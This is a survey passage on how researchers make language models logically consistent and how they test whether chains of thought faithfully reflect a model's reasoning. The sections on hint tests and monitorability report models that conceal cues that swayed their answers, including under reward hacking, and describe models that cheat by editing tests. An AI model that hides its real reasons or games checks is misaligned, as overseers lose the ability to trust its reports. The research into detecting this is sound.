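In the sparrow case, with invented numbers, the model assigns confidence 0.95 to the claim that a sparrow is a bird and 0.6 to the claim that it has no feet. The rule that birds have feet has weight 0.9. The solver can reverse the first claim for a penalty of 0.95, break the rule for 0.9, or reverse the second claim for 0.6. It selects the lowest penalty, which gives the correct answer that a sparrow has feet.

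Now suppose the model is less confident that a sparrow is a bird (0.55) and more confident that it has no feet (0.8). It also answers, with confidence 0.2, that sparrows have feathers, and a second rule with weight 0.7 states that anything with feathers is a bird. Changing the answer about feet incurs a penalty of 0.8. Changing the answer about being a bird incurs 0.55, and changing the answer about feathers as well, to satisfy the second rule, brings the total to 0.75. The solver chooses the second repair because its total penalty is lower. This makes the three answers consistent but increases the number of wrong ones from one to three.

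Kassner and colleagues tested BeliefBank on 12,525 simple statements about 85 animals and plants. They measured accuracy with F1, which combines the share of "true" answers that are right with the share of true statements that the model labels true. The solver raised F1 from 69.3 to 85.8 and brought consistency with the rules to about 95%.

Much of this gain was possible because Macaw's mistakes were mostly false statements that it labelled true. It labelled about 98% of the true statements correctly, but only about 54% of the statements it labelled true really were. Rules that stop anything from belonging to two incompatible categories are good at catching such errors. For instance, Macaw classified a pine as both a plant and a vertebrate. The solver correctly rejected "vertebrate", because rejecting "plant" would have clashed with other answers, such as that a pine is a tree. The rules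 also added knowledge, because Kassner and colleagues had selected them from databases and checked many of them by hand. BeliefBank therefore doesn't show that coherence alone makes a model more accurate.

The solver also changed some correct answers to wrong ones. Macaw correctly answered that a rat is not a cat, but it also answered that rats have tails and catch mice. Several weak rules linked such traits to cats, and together they outweighed the correct answer, so the solver reversed it.

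### Training on logical rules

A solver has to run every time the answers change, whereas training can build the rules into the model. In *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025) trained models this way and called them LoCo-LMs. Training adjusts a model to reduce a number called the loss. For a LoCo-LM, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that a rule holds, calculated from the probabilities the model gives to each statement.

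Consider the rule that if a sparrow is a bird, it has feet. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.9 to the sparrow being a bird and 0.4 to its having feet. The rule fails only if the first statement is true and the second is false. Calanzone and colleagues treat the two statements as independent, so the chance of failure is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. The rule holds with probability 0.46, and the loss is −ln 0.46, or about 0.78.

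Raising the probability that a sparrow has feet to 0.9 would cut the loss to 0.09. But lowering the probability that a sparrow is a bird to 0.1 would cut it to 0.06, so the model could satisfy the rule by unlearning a fact. Calanzone and colleagues avoid this by also supplying the known truth value of the statement that a sparrow is a bird. The loss then depends on the probability that the sparrow is a bird and has feet, which is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. Unlearning that sparrows are birds would lower this probability to 0.04 and raise the loss from 1.02 to 3.22.

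Llama-2-7B, a small Meta model from 2023, was trained on BeliefBank's facts and rules. The scores below run from 0 to 1. Factuality is an F1 score against known answers, and the other columns measure agreement among the model's own answers. Reverse implication tests the contrapositive of a rule. For example, "if a sparrow is a bird, it has feet" becomes "if a sparrow has no feet, it isn't a bird."

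| Rules used in training | Factuality | Negation | Implication | Reverse implication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Negation only | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.14 | 0.68 |
| Implication with known facts | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.52 |
| Both | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.82 |

Training on implication made the model almost perfect on plain facts and on implication, but it now contradicted itself on nearly every pair of a statement and its negation. Some models on CRTBench likewise answered plain questions accurately but were inconsistent on their logical variants. Training on both kinds of rule gave the best overall consistency but made the model somewhat less factual.

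Fluri and colleagues saw a similar problem when they tried to improve consistency with instructions alone. They told GPT-4 to write down the opposite of each forecasting question and answer both together. Large contradictions between a question and its negation fell from 10.9% to 2.9% of cases, but large disagreements between paraphrases rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

The logical loss is most useful when known facts are scarce. Calanzone and colleagues trained Macaw on a limited set of facts, about 90% of which were false statements. With ordinary training, it learned to answer "false" to almost everything and had an F1 of 0.03. Its implication consistency was still 0.72, because a model that affirms few statements can violate few implications. With the logical loss, F1 was 0.96 and consistency was 0.99. ConCoRD, a solver-based system, scored 0.91 on both. With 75% of a larger set of facts, ordinary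 training did just as well as the logical loss.

This training also depends on someone writing correct rules beforehand. Calanzone and colleagues warn that wrong rules could damage consistency and fluency.

### Cleaning up preferences

Developers also use language models as judges, for example to decide which of two summaries is better. A consistent judge that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C, and its choice doesn't depend on which summary it reads first. Developers often train models on human comparisons, and these can contain contradictions too. *Aligning with Logic* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) presents a method called REPAIR that removes these contradictions.

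REPAIR scores each item by its wins minus its losses, divided by the number of comparisons it appears in. Suppose people prefer A to B twice, B to C twice and C to A once. A then scores 1/3, B scores 0 and C scores −1/3, which gives the ranking A, B, C. REPAIR generates new comparisons from this ranking, so the single preference for C over A becomes a preference for A over C. Like majority voting, this assumes that the judgement that conflicts with the others was a mistake.

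Liu and colleagues tested the method on human comparisons of summaries, after flipping 10% of them at random to add noise. They trained Llama-3-8B, another small Meta model, on different versions of the data. All the figures are percentages:

| Training data | Agreement with people | Groups of five without a cycle | Same choice in either order | Consistent under negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3 | 81.1 | 70.2 | 63.8 |
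| Noisy comparisons | 70.3 | 91.9 | 88.4 | 61.0 |
| REPAIR | 70.1 | 95.4 | 91.2 | 60.8 |
| REPAIR plus negated questions | 69.7 | 95.2 | 90.5 | 87.9 |

A cycle is a set of preferences that runs in a circle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. A judge who tossed a coin for each pair would still avoid cycles in about 12% of groups of five items.

Training on comparisons, even noisy ones, produced most of the improvement. Cleaning the comparisons made the model more consistent but did not make it agree with people more often. REPAIR also increased the number of comparisons from 14,800 to 30,900, so some of its benefit may come from having more data. Consistency under negation improved only when Liu and colleagues trained the model directly on negated questions.

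They argue that consistent judges are still more useful, because sorting a list by pairwise comparison works badly if the comparisons contain cycles. The evidence is thin. They had five models sort summaries and compared the results with human rankings. Mistral-7B, which was second best at avoiding cycles, produced the worst rankings. How well a model ranked the summaries was much more closely related to how well it agreed with people than to how well it avoided cycles.

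### Teaching a model to ignore misleading cues

In *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) trained a model to respond the same way with and without a misleading cue. They asked GPT-3.5 Turbo multiple-choice questions and saved its reasoning and answers. They then added a remark to each question suggesting that the user favoured a particular option, and trained the model to give its saved response. They chose the suggested option at random, so it was sometimes correct, to keep the model from learning to reject whatever the user suggested.

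Chua and colleagues measured how much more often the model chose a particular wrong answer when a cue pointed to it. On kinds of task that were not in its training, this increase fell from 23% to 3%. Some of that drop came from extra training of any sort, since the increase fell only to 16% in a model they trained on its own responses to ordinary questions.

The training also helped with eight other cues that it had not included. Their average effect fell from 43% to 27%, compared with 38% for ordinary extra training. The results varied widely:

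- When the user asked "Are you sure?", the share of right answers that the model abandoned fell from 50% to 17%. Every trial began with a right answer, so the test can't distinguish good judgement from stubbornness, which has costs of its own.
- When the prompt contained an argument for a wrong answer, the effect fell only from 67% to 59%.
- When the model had to choose between two texts, swapping their order changed its choice in 49% of cases, against 51% before. Chua and colleagues suspect that this was harder to fix because the prompt contained no remark for the model to ignore.

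In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind applied the same training to a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. They also tried training the model's internal activations, rather than its words, to match with and without the cue. Both methods made the model less sycophantic.

This training doesn't require anyone to know the right answers, so it is cheap and developers can use it on questions that are too hard to mark. But the saved response is only the model's answer when nobody is leading it. If that answer is wrong, the training teaches the model to stick to it under pressure.

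### Coherence as the only signal

If a model can learn to ignore cues without an answer key, it might also learn the truth just by making its answers fit together. The negation rule shows why this is difficult. Let *p* be the probability a model gives to "an albatross is a bird" and *q* the probability it gives to "an albatross is not a bird". In the loss that Calanzone and colleagues use, the probability that exactly one of the two is true is:

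*p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*q*

This equals 1 if *p* is 1 and *q* is 0, or if *p* is 0 and *q* is 1. Training rewards the truth and its opposite equally, so the result depends on where the model starts. If *p* is 0.6 and *q* is 0.45, training pushes *p* up and *q* down. If *p* is 0.4 and *q* is 0.55, it pushes *p* down and *q* up. Like majority voting, it strengthens whichever answer the model already leans towards.

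The version of Llama-2-7B that Calanzone and colleagues trained only on negation is a small test of this, because the rule contains no information about which statements are true. The model contradicted itself less often under negation, but its factuality fell from 0.27 to 0.22. (Their text describes a gain in factuality from this training, which doesn't match the averaged scores in their table.)

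In 2022, Burns and colleagues instead required the two probabilities to add up to one. As with the forecasting checks, a model could pass by answering 50% to everything, so a trainer also has to penalise answers near 50%.

Adding more rules excludes more falsehoods. For example, a model that had every fact backwards would say that a dog is a bird and has no feet, which breaks the rule that birds have feet. But no set of general rules excludes every false account of the world, because an account can be consistent and still be false, as a novel can. Known facts are needed to identify which consistent account is true, and in the experiments with Llama-2-7B, factuality rose only in the versions that included known facts.

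### How much consistency to demand

Full consistency may not be reasonable. In the preface paradox, which the philosopher David Makinson described in 1965, an author has good reason to believe every statement in her book but writes in the preface that the book surely contains a mistake. Her beliefs cannot all be true, yet giving up any of them seems unreasonable. If the book makes 300 statements, each with an independent 99% chance of being true, the chance that all are true is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so she should be about 95% confident that at least one is false.

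A solver like BeliefBank's would handle this badly. The penalty is 0.99 for rejecting any one statement but only 0.95 for rejecting the preface, so the solver would make the author consistent by having her claim that the book is free of errors. A language model that answers thousands of questions is in much the same position as the author, and it should be able to say that some of its answers are probably wrong.

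The paradox disappears if the author states probabilities. Giving 99% to each statement and 5% to all of them being true doesn't break the laws of probability. So one response is to require consistent probabilities rather than consistent yes-or-no answers.

None of this excuses a model that says sparrows are birds and all birds have feet, but denies that sparrows have feet. Doubt accumulates with each uncertain premise, but two premises add little. If a model is 95% sure that a sparrow is a bird and 95% sure that all birds have feet, it should be at least 90% sure that sparrows have feet. With 300 premises at 99% each, the doubts add up to more than 100%, so the premises no longer guarantee any minimum probability for the conclusion. It is therefore reasonable to insist on consistency within small groups of closely linked answers and to tolerate more inconsistency across thousands.

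The amount of checking required supports the same conclusion. Cheng and colleagues note that the work of checking every group of three answers grows with the cube of the number of questions. A set of 1,000 questions has about 166 million such groups. Even checking them all can miss contradictions. For example, a judge who prefers A to B, B to C, C to D and D to A, but has compared no other pairs, passes every three-item check.

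Checking all the answers together is far harder. A hundred yes-or-no questions have about 10³⁰ possible combinations of answers, and every known general method for deciding whether a set of logical statements can all be true takes exponentially longer in the worst case as the set grows. Small rules are much easier, and Calanzone and colleagues processed each one from BeliefBank in 2.5 milliseconds. They also point out that a solver guarantees consistency only among the answers it considers in a single run, so it may give the same fact a different truth value in another run.

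## How can we test whether a stated reasoning step was really used?

A reader can check whether each step in a chain of thought follows from the one before, but can't tell from the text whether the model relied on it. In an example from *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025), a model is asked whether the product of the two smallest primes is greater than their sum. It writes that the product is 6, then that 2 + 3 = 23, and concludes that the answer is yes because 6 is greater than 5. The 5 can't have come from the written sum. If the model had written "2 + 3 = 5", readers would have had no reason to doubt that it used that step.

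To test this well, testers have to change the question, the written reasoning or the model itself, and observe the effect. Checking that the answer is right doesn't help much, since *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) found only a weak association between correct answers and faithful reasoning. Having another language model judge the reasoning doesn't help much either. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, using BonaFide, a set of chains of thought whose faithfulness is known from the way the tasks work. In their experiments with Qwen3, the judge's accuracy, averaged over faithful and unfaithful chains, was 58%, while guessing would score 50%.

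### Hint tests

A hint test changes the question. It goes back to Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, whose prompts included worked examples that favoured one option, for instance because the right answer was always (A). According to Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, the model's answer followed the bias, but its chain of thought gave a different explanation and never mentioned the bias.

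The usual procedure now has four steps:

1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the model's answer.
2. Ask it again with a cue that points to a particular wrong option, such as "A professor thinks the answer is 660 mg."
3. Keep the cases in which the model switched to that option.
4. Count the share of those cases in which the chain of thought admits that the cue influenced the answer.

Suppose a tester asks 1,000 questions and the model switches to the suggested option on 150 of them. If the reasoning mentions the cue in 60 of those 150 cases, the score is 60/150, or 40%.

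Some of the 150 answers would have changed anyway, because models vary from run to run and react to irrelevant text. To estimate how many, the tester can replace the cue with a neutral sentence and count how often the model switches to the same wrong options. Suppose it does so 30 times. The cue then caused only about 120 of the 150 changes, and the other 30 should not count in the score. If none of those 30 chains mentions the cue, all 60 that do are among the 120, and the corrected score is 50%. If all 30 mention it, only 30 of the 120 do, and the score is 25%. The tester doesn't know which changes the cue caused, so the true score could be anywhere between 25% and 50%.

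The correction matters most for weak cues. If the model switched 40 times with the cue and 30 times without it, the cue would have caused only about ten of the switches, so a score based on all 40 would mean very little.

A hint test is useful because the tester knows at least one thing that influenced the answers. But it can't check the rest of the reasoning. An explanation could acknowledge the influence of the professor's answer and still include a made-up calculation to support it. The test also covers only cases in which the hint changed the answer, and ordinary questions rarely come with a planted wrong answer.

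A model that doesn't mention the cue may still have used the reasoning it wrote. The cue might lead it to consider 660 mg, and it might then write down a bad argument for that dose and follow it. To look for such cases, Zaman and Srivastava (2026), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, took answers that a hint test had labelled unfaithful and replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots. If the answer changes, the model had been relying on the text. They reasonably conclude that a chain isn't proven unfaithful just because it leaves out the hint, but a chain that the model really used can still mislead readers by omitting why the model went in that direction.

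### What counts as admitting the cue?

Someone, or some program, has to decide whether a chain of thought admits the cue. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, tested how much this decision affects the score. He took 10,276 cases in which 12 open reasoning models had switched to a suggested wrong answer, and classified them all in three ways:

- A keyword search looked for 38 patterns of words, such as "the professor suggested". It found an admission in 74.4% of cases.
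- A combined method used the same search, then sent the cases without a match to a panel of three language models, which decided by majority. It found an admission in 82.6%.
- A single language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the cue had served as a reason for the answer, as opposed to a passing mention. It found an admission in 69.7%.

The gap between the combined method and the Claude judge depended heavily on the kind of cue:

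| Source of the suggested answer | Cases | Combined method | Claude judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The model's own earlier answer | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Metadata attached to the question | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| Code that grades the answer | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Information obtained improperly | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% |

(Young also gives keyword rates for each kind of cue, but they average about 82%, which doesn't match his overall figure of 74.4%.)

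With the professor's opinion, the combined method found an admission in 883 cases where the Claude judge found none, and the reverse happened twice. In a typical disagreement, the model writes that the professor suggested B and that, after careful analysis, it also arrives at B. The keyword search counts this as an admission, but the Claude judge doesn't, because the model presents its own analysis as the reason for its answer.

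Young considers both readings defensible. The Claude judge's reading seems better for strict faithfulness. In all these cases, the model had given a different answer before it saw the professor's opinion, so its claim to have reached B independently is probably false in most of them. The looser reading is useful for another purpose, since a reader who sees the professor's name at least knows what to be suspicious of.

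The choice of method also affects which models look most faithful. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models under the combined method, with 98.9%, and seventh under the Claude judge, with 68.3%. OLMo-3.1-32B went from ninth to third. For DeepSeek-R1, the two methods gave 94.8% and 74.8%. An earlier study by Anthropic had reported 39%, but it used different prompts, a different version of the model and another judge. Young had no human labels to compare with, so he couldn't determine which method is most accurate.

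Scores also depend on which text the tester searches, because many reasoning models produce a long stretch of thinking and then a shorter answer for the user. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 10,506 cases in which a hint swayed the answer of one of 12 open models. The models acknowledged the hint only in the thinking in 55.4% of cases, only in the answer in 0.5%, in both in 32.3%, and in neither in 11.8%. They would therefore score about 88% if the tester searched the thinking and 33% if the tester searched only the answer. *Lie to Me* (2026), the study that supplied Young's data, found a similar gap but warns that its figures come from keyword matching and are only approximate.

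### Changing the written reasoning

Intervention tests don't depend on whether a model admits anything. The tester alters the chain of thought and checks whether the answer changes. Lanham and colleagues developed four versions, which later researchers have adapted many times:

- Truncation: cut the chain off after each sentence and make the model answer at once. If the answer is already the same as the final one, the model didn't need the remaining sentences.
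- Inserted mistakes: replace one sentence with a wrong version and let the model continue from there. A change in the answer suggests that the model was using the text.
- Paraphrase: reword part of the chain and let the model continue. If accuracy drops, the particular wording may have carried information that a reader can't see.
- Filler: replace the chain with a row of dots. If the dots improve accuracy as much as the reasoning did, the benefit came from having more time to compute, and not from the steps.

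The researchers ran these tests in 2023 on an Anthropic model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), using eight sets of multiple-choice questions. One question states that 30% of a population own a television and that 24% of those own at least four, and asks what share of the population owns at least four. The model had correctly calculated 24% of 30% as 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in its written reasoning, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67% instead of its original answer. The model was evidently using the written figure, at least after the researchers had replaced it with a false one.

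The results varied greatly between tasks. Lanham and colleagues cut or altered the chain at different points and scored each task by roughly the average share of answers that changed. On algebra problems, the score was 0.44 for truncation and 0.52 for inserted mistakes. On easy science questions, it was 0.02 and 0.07, so the model nearly always gave the same answer despite these changes. Paraphrasing barely affected accuracy, and filler didn't improve it.

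The model's reliance on its written reasoning was only loosely related to how much the reasoning improved accuracy. On a set of logic questions, writing out the steps raised accuracy by only one percentage point, yet the scores for truncation and inserted mistakes were the second highest of the eight sets. The model was following its written steps, but they didn't often lead it to a better answer.

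### When the answer doesn't change

If deleting a step doesn't change the answer, that alone doesn't show whether the model used the step. Suppose a tester deletes the conversion to kilograms from the reasoning on the dose problem and the model still answers 300 mg. The model may never have used the conversion, or, because the question still gives the weight in pounds, it may have converted it again without writing the result down.

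The model could also calculate the answer in two ways. A dose of 15 mg per kilogram is about 6.8 mg per pound, and 44 pounds × 6.8 mg per pound is also about 300 mg. A model that does both calculations internally will still give the right dose unless a tester blocks both. A tester who blocks one calculation at a time would conclude that neither mattered, even though the model used both.

A changed answer is ambiguous too. Language models are very sensitive to the text in their context, so a planted mistake may override a process that didn't depend on the original sentence. If a tester changes 20 kg to 30 kg and the model then answers 450 mg, it has used the false figure, but it may have reached its original answer without using the true one.

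Scores can also reflect a model's preference for certain answer options. A model that picks (A) 90% of the time, regardless of the question, will give the same answer with and without its reasoning at least 81% of the time, since 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. A tester could mistake this for evidence that the model ignores its reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) found that this preference distorted the scores of weak models. After a correction for it, unfaithfulness scores rose almost linearly with models' accuracy on a task. One explanation is that capable models know the material well enough not to need the written steps. In that case, the tests partly measure how easy the questions are for a model, and a low faithfulness score on easy questions isn't evidence that its explanations are false.

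### Making the model forget a step

Deleting a sentence from a chain of thought may leave the same knowledge inside the model, so a tester can try to delete the knowledge instead. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, split a chain of thought into sentences and, for each sentence, trained a fresh copy of the model to make that sentence less likely. They targeted only content words, such as nouns, verbs and numbers, so that the model would lose the information but keep its ability to write reasoning. They then had the altered model answer the original question without a chain of thought. They counted the whole chain as faithful if unlearning at least one sentence changed the answer.

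The method works only if the training removes the right information and little else. Across four small models and four sets of questions, the training cut the probability of the targeted sentences by 19% to 72%. Accuracy on a general exam fell by at most 0.3 points, and 95% to 99.5% of answers to other questions from the same set stayed the same.

Tutek and colleagues compared unlearning reasoning steps with inserting mistakes into the written reasoning. Unlearning changed the answer for more of the reasoning chains in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and question set. For Llama-3-8B on grade-school science questions, unlearning changed the answer for 40% of chains, and inserted mistakes did so for 16%. This fits the idea that models often make up for errors in the text by using information stored in their parameters.

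They describe their score as a lower bound on faithfulness, because an unchanged answer may mean that the training failed to erase the step or that the model could reach the answer another way. But the score can also be too high. If forgetting one sentence changes about 3% of unrelated answers, and a chain has about five sentences, then around 14% of chains would count as faithful from side effects alone (1 − 0.97⁵). The real figure is probably lower, because some of the unrelated questions may have needed the erased fact, but it is still large enough to matter when scores are between 22% and 71%.

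The result also depends on how strongly the tester tries to erase the step. The more the training reduced the probability of the sentences, the more answers changed, with a correlation of 0.935. Tutek and colleagues take this as a sign that the models' reasoning is generally faithful. The correlation also means that two testers who erase steps with different strength will report different levels of faithfulness for the same model.

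The result also depends on how the sentences are counted. If forgetting only one sentence out of five changes the answer, the chain passes, even though the model may not have used the other four. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) instead scores the share of sentences that change the answer when forgotten, which would be 0.2 in this case.

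A more basic limitation is that the test covers only questions that the model answers the same way with and without a chain of thought. It excludes questions where writing the steps changed the answer, and the steps probably matter most for those. The test is therefore better at checking whether a stated fact is part of the model's knowledge about a question than at checking whether the model used the written steps to do a long calculation.

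Tutek and colleagues also asked people how strongly each sentence supported the model's answer, for a sample of 100 questions. The ratings correlated at only 0.15 with how much the answer's probability fell when the model forgot the sentence. Jacovi and Goldberg's warning that people's ratings measure plausibility rather than faithfulness seems to apply here.

### Looking inside the model

A language model processes each token it reads or writes in a series of stages called layers, which compute long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can record, copy or change these numbers while the model runs, without retraining it.

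In activation patching, a researcher copies activations from one run of a model into another. Suppose a model answers the dose question for a child of 44 lb (20 kg), whose dose is 300 mg, and then for a child of 66 lb (30 kg), whose dose is 450 mg. The researcher repeats the 44 lb run but replaces the activations at the written words "20 kg" with those at "30 kg" from the other run. If the model now answers 450 mg, although the text still shows 20 kg, the answer depends on what the model computed at that step. If it still answers 300 mg, the information probably reached the answer some other way. As with edits to the text, this test can miss a step that the model normally uses, because a backup route can supply the same information.

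Patching can also show whether reasoning can influence an answer the model gives directly. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Chen and colleagues took features of the activations from a run with a chain of thought, inserted them into a run without one, and measured how much more probable the answer became. An increase shows that those features can push the model towards the answer, but not that the model needs them.

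In circuit tracing, researchers try to map the whole computation as a graph. The nodes are pieces of internal activity, and the links show how strongly each piece affects the next. Wang, Wang and colleagues cite work by Shen and colleagues that builds such a graph for each sentence and measures how far it differs from the stated reasoning. In the dose problem, a researcher would look for a path from the 44 in the question, through something that represents 20 kg, to the 300 in the answer. A direct path from the child's name to 300 would suggest that the model had memorized the case.

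A less demanding way to use a graph is to work only with the text and the model's probabilities. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, first identify which earlier steps are needed to justify each later one, and then measure whether the model relies on anything else. In a simplified version for the final answer, suppose the model gives 300 mg a probability of 0.2 with only the question, 0.4 when it also sees the two steps that justify the answer, and 0.8 when it sees the entire chain, including a stray remark that the last patient got 300 mg. Each addition doubles the probability, which counts as one bit of information. The unfaithful share is 50%, because half of the information came from text that the stated argument doesn't rely on. The method can reveal reliance on the wrong part of the chain, but only if the tester has correctly identified which steps justify which.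 It can't detect an influence that never appears in the text.

The concept-intervention test from Wang, Wang and colleagues asks whether a chain of thought involves the same internal concepts as the model's direct answer. They use a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that translates activations into a short list of active features, each of which ideally stands for one concept. The test has three steps:

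1. Run the model once with only the question and once with the question and its chain of thought. List the features that are active in both runs at the point where the model gives its answer.
2. Subtract those shared features from the activations in the run without the chain.
3. Measure how far the probability of the answer falls. If it drops from 0.9 to 0.3, the score is 0.6.

Removing the same number of randomly chosen unshared features hardly changed the probability, which suggests that the drop in probability wasn't simply damage from removing features. Removing the most strongly active features had only a slightly larger effect than removing the shared ones.

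Across five open models, the two runs usually shared many features, but the amount of overlap only weakly predicted the effect of removing them. Among cases with above-median overlap, 54% had an above-median effect, compared with the 50% expected if the two were unrelated. The effect also varied by layer, with the largest drops usually in the middle-to-late layers, so a single score for a model can obscure large differences between layers. Some of the features that mattered most for the answer did not correspond to anything in the written reasoning.

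In this test, both runs contain the question, so a shared feature may come from the question rather than the reasoning. If the researchers removed a feature for "medicine", the model might well get the dose wrong, whether or not it had used the conversion it wrote. A high score shows that the chain and the direct answer use the same internal features, but not that the written steps produced the answer. Like unlearning, the test covers only questions that the model answers the same way with and without a chain of thought.

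### Monitorability

Sometimes people care more about whether an explanation warns them of a problem than about whether it is faithful. Monitorability is how well an observer can predict a property of a model's behaviour, such as cheating, from its chain of thought. Suppose a model sometimes cheats by editing the tests its programs must pass. An observer reads only the chains of thought from 100 runs with cheating and 100 without, and flags 80 of the cheating runs and 10 of the others. The chains are then fairly good evidence of cheating, even if the model never gives its real reasons.

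Reasoning can be monitorable without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random punctuation whenever its answer is wrong. The highlights are useless as explanations, but an observer who noticed the pattern could catch every error. Faithful reasoning can also be hard to monitor. A model might accurately describe each of 500 edits to a large program, and the observer might still miss the one that disables a test.

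Monitorability also depends on the observer and the behavior being monitored. A more skilled observer raises it without any change in the model, and a reasoning chain that reveals cheating may reveal nothing about flattery. Young cites Meek and colleagues (2025) on how faithfulness and monitorability can diverge when outside models read the reasoning. When a model in Young's own results names the professor and then claims to have reached the same answer independently, its explanation is probably unfaithful, but it still gives a useful clue to an observer who wants to know whether the professor influenced the model.

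### Do the tests agree?

Closely related tests tend to agree. Lanham and colleagues got almost the same ranking of their eight tasks by truncating the reasoning as by inserting mistakes into it. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) compared three ways to score how much an answer changes after the same intervention and found correlations of at least 0.67 between the scores. This agreement is only weak evidence that the tests work, because if a model redoes a deleted step without showing it, they will all be wrong in the same way.

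Different kinds of test can disagree. Tutek and colleagues tested four models on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps. Phi-3 had the highest score for inserted mistakes (50%) and the lowest for unlearning (22%). The unlearning result may be less reliable, since the unlearning had reduced the probability of Phi-3's sentences by only 19%, the smallest reduction in the study.

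We should expect some disagreement between the tests because they measure different things. A hint test measures whether a model discloses a known influence, truncation measures whether its answer depends on the written text, and unlearning measures whether its answer depends on the knowledge behind that text. A model can therefore pass one test and fail another even when both tests are sound. To check whether a test works, researchers need cases where they already know which reasoning is faithful.

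*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) creates such cases by editing facts inside a model. Suppose a model answers that Rihanna isn't a researcher because it has her stored as a singer. An explanation that mentions her singing is then faithful, and one that cites the number of albums she has sold is not. A test's score is how often it rates the faithful explanation higher. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) made a similar check with two models, one of which was more faithful by an outside criterion. A measure of how much the answer shifts when the chain of thought is removed distinguished the two models but scored the less faithful one higher.

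In *Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness*, Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva (2026) present BonaFide, the broadest check of faithfulness tests so far. They built it from tasks whose outputs reveal how the model must have produced them. If a model can reach a certain output only through a certain intermediate result, it must have computed that result, whatever its chain of thought contains. They labelled 3,066 chains from ten models this way and ran the leading tests on them. Most tests did little better than chance, and they did worse on longer chains. The best had a 70% chance of ranking a random faithful chain above a random unfaithful one, compared with 50% for guessing. For single steps, the best figure was 59%, from a different test.

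Detectors that learn from labelled examples have done better on the same data. Wang, He and colleagues trained a simple classifier on Qwen3's activations at the end of each chain, and it reached a balanced accuracy of 82% on BonaFide, compared with 54% for truncation. Their own method, which tracks how activations change across layers and during the reasoning, reached 85%. But on logic questions from FaithCoT-Bench, the simple classifier scored only 56%, while truncation scored 70%. The labels may partly explain this reversal. Gur-Arieh and colleagues object that the few earlier benchmarks relied on stand-ins for faithfulness, such as how plausible the reasoning looks, and a detector trained on such labels would learn to recognise plausible reasoning instead.

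## How faithful are the explanations of current models?

Current models' explanations often leave out something that influenced the answer. How often this happens depends on the model, the kind of influence, and whether the reader sees the model's thinking or only its final answer. Most figures come from hint tests, which cover just one kind of omission, so nobody yet knows what share of a model's ordinary explanations is faithful.

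### Anthropic's 2025 study

Later studies usually compare their results with those of a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which planted six kinds of cue in multiple-choice questions and recorded how often two reasoning models admitted being swayed by them. According to *Lie to Me*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the cue in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Chains of thought that left out the cue tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a long explanation was no evidence that the model had disclosed the cue. When reinforcement learning taught a model to exploit cues for reward, the model mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

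*Lie to Me* uses the same six kinds of cue as Chen and colleagues: a professor's opinion, the model's own earlier answer, metadata, the grader's expected answer, an answer key obtained without authorisation, and an ordering that puts the suggested option first. Its cues are more obvious, which may partly explain why DeepSeek-R1 scored much higher in the newer test. For instance, Chen and colleagues put the grader's expected answer in a snippet of Python code, while *Lie to Me* gives it in plain English, which is easier to notice and mention.

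### Twelve open models

In *Lie to Me*, Young tested 12 open models from nine developers on 498 questions, 300 from a broad exam covering 57 subjects and 198 from a set of graduate-level science questions. Each model answered every question once without a cue and once with each of the six cues. The first column of figures below gives the share of swayed answers for which a judge, Claude Sonnet 4, found that the chain of thought acknowledged the cue. The second column, from *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, gives the share in which a keyword search found words related to the cue in the thinking but not in the answer.

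| Model | Chain acknowledges the cue | Cue words in the thinking only |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 92.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 93.0% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81.0% | 88.3% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 75.3% | 94.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 23.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 73.1% | 84.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 19.6% |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 62.8% | 36.9% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 60.9% | 32.2% |
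| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 56.9% | 58.9% |
| QwQ-32B | 56.3% | 43.7% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 32.6% |

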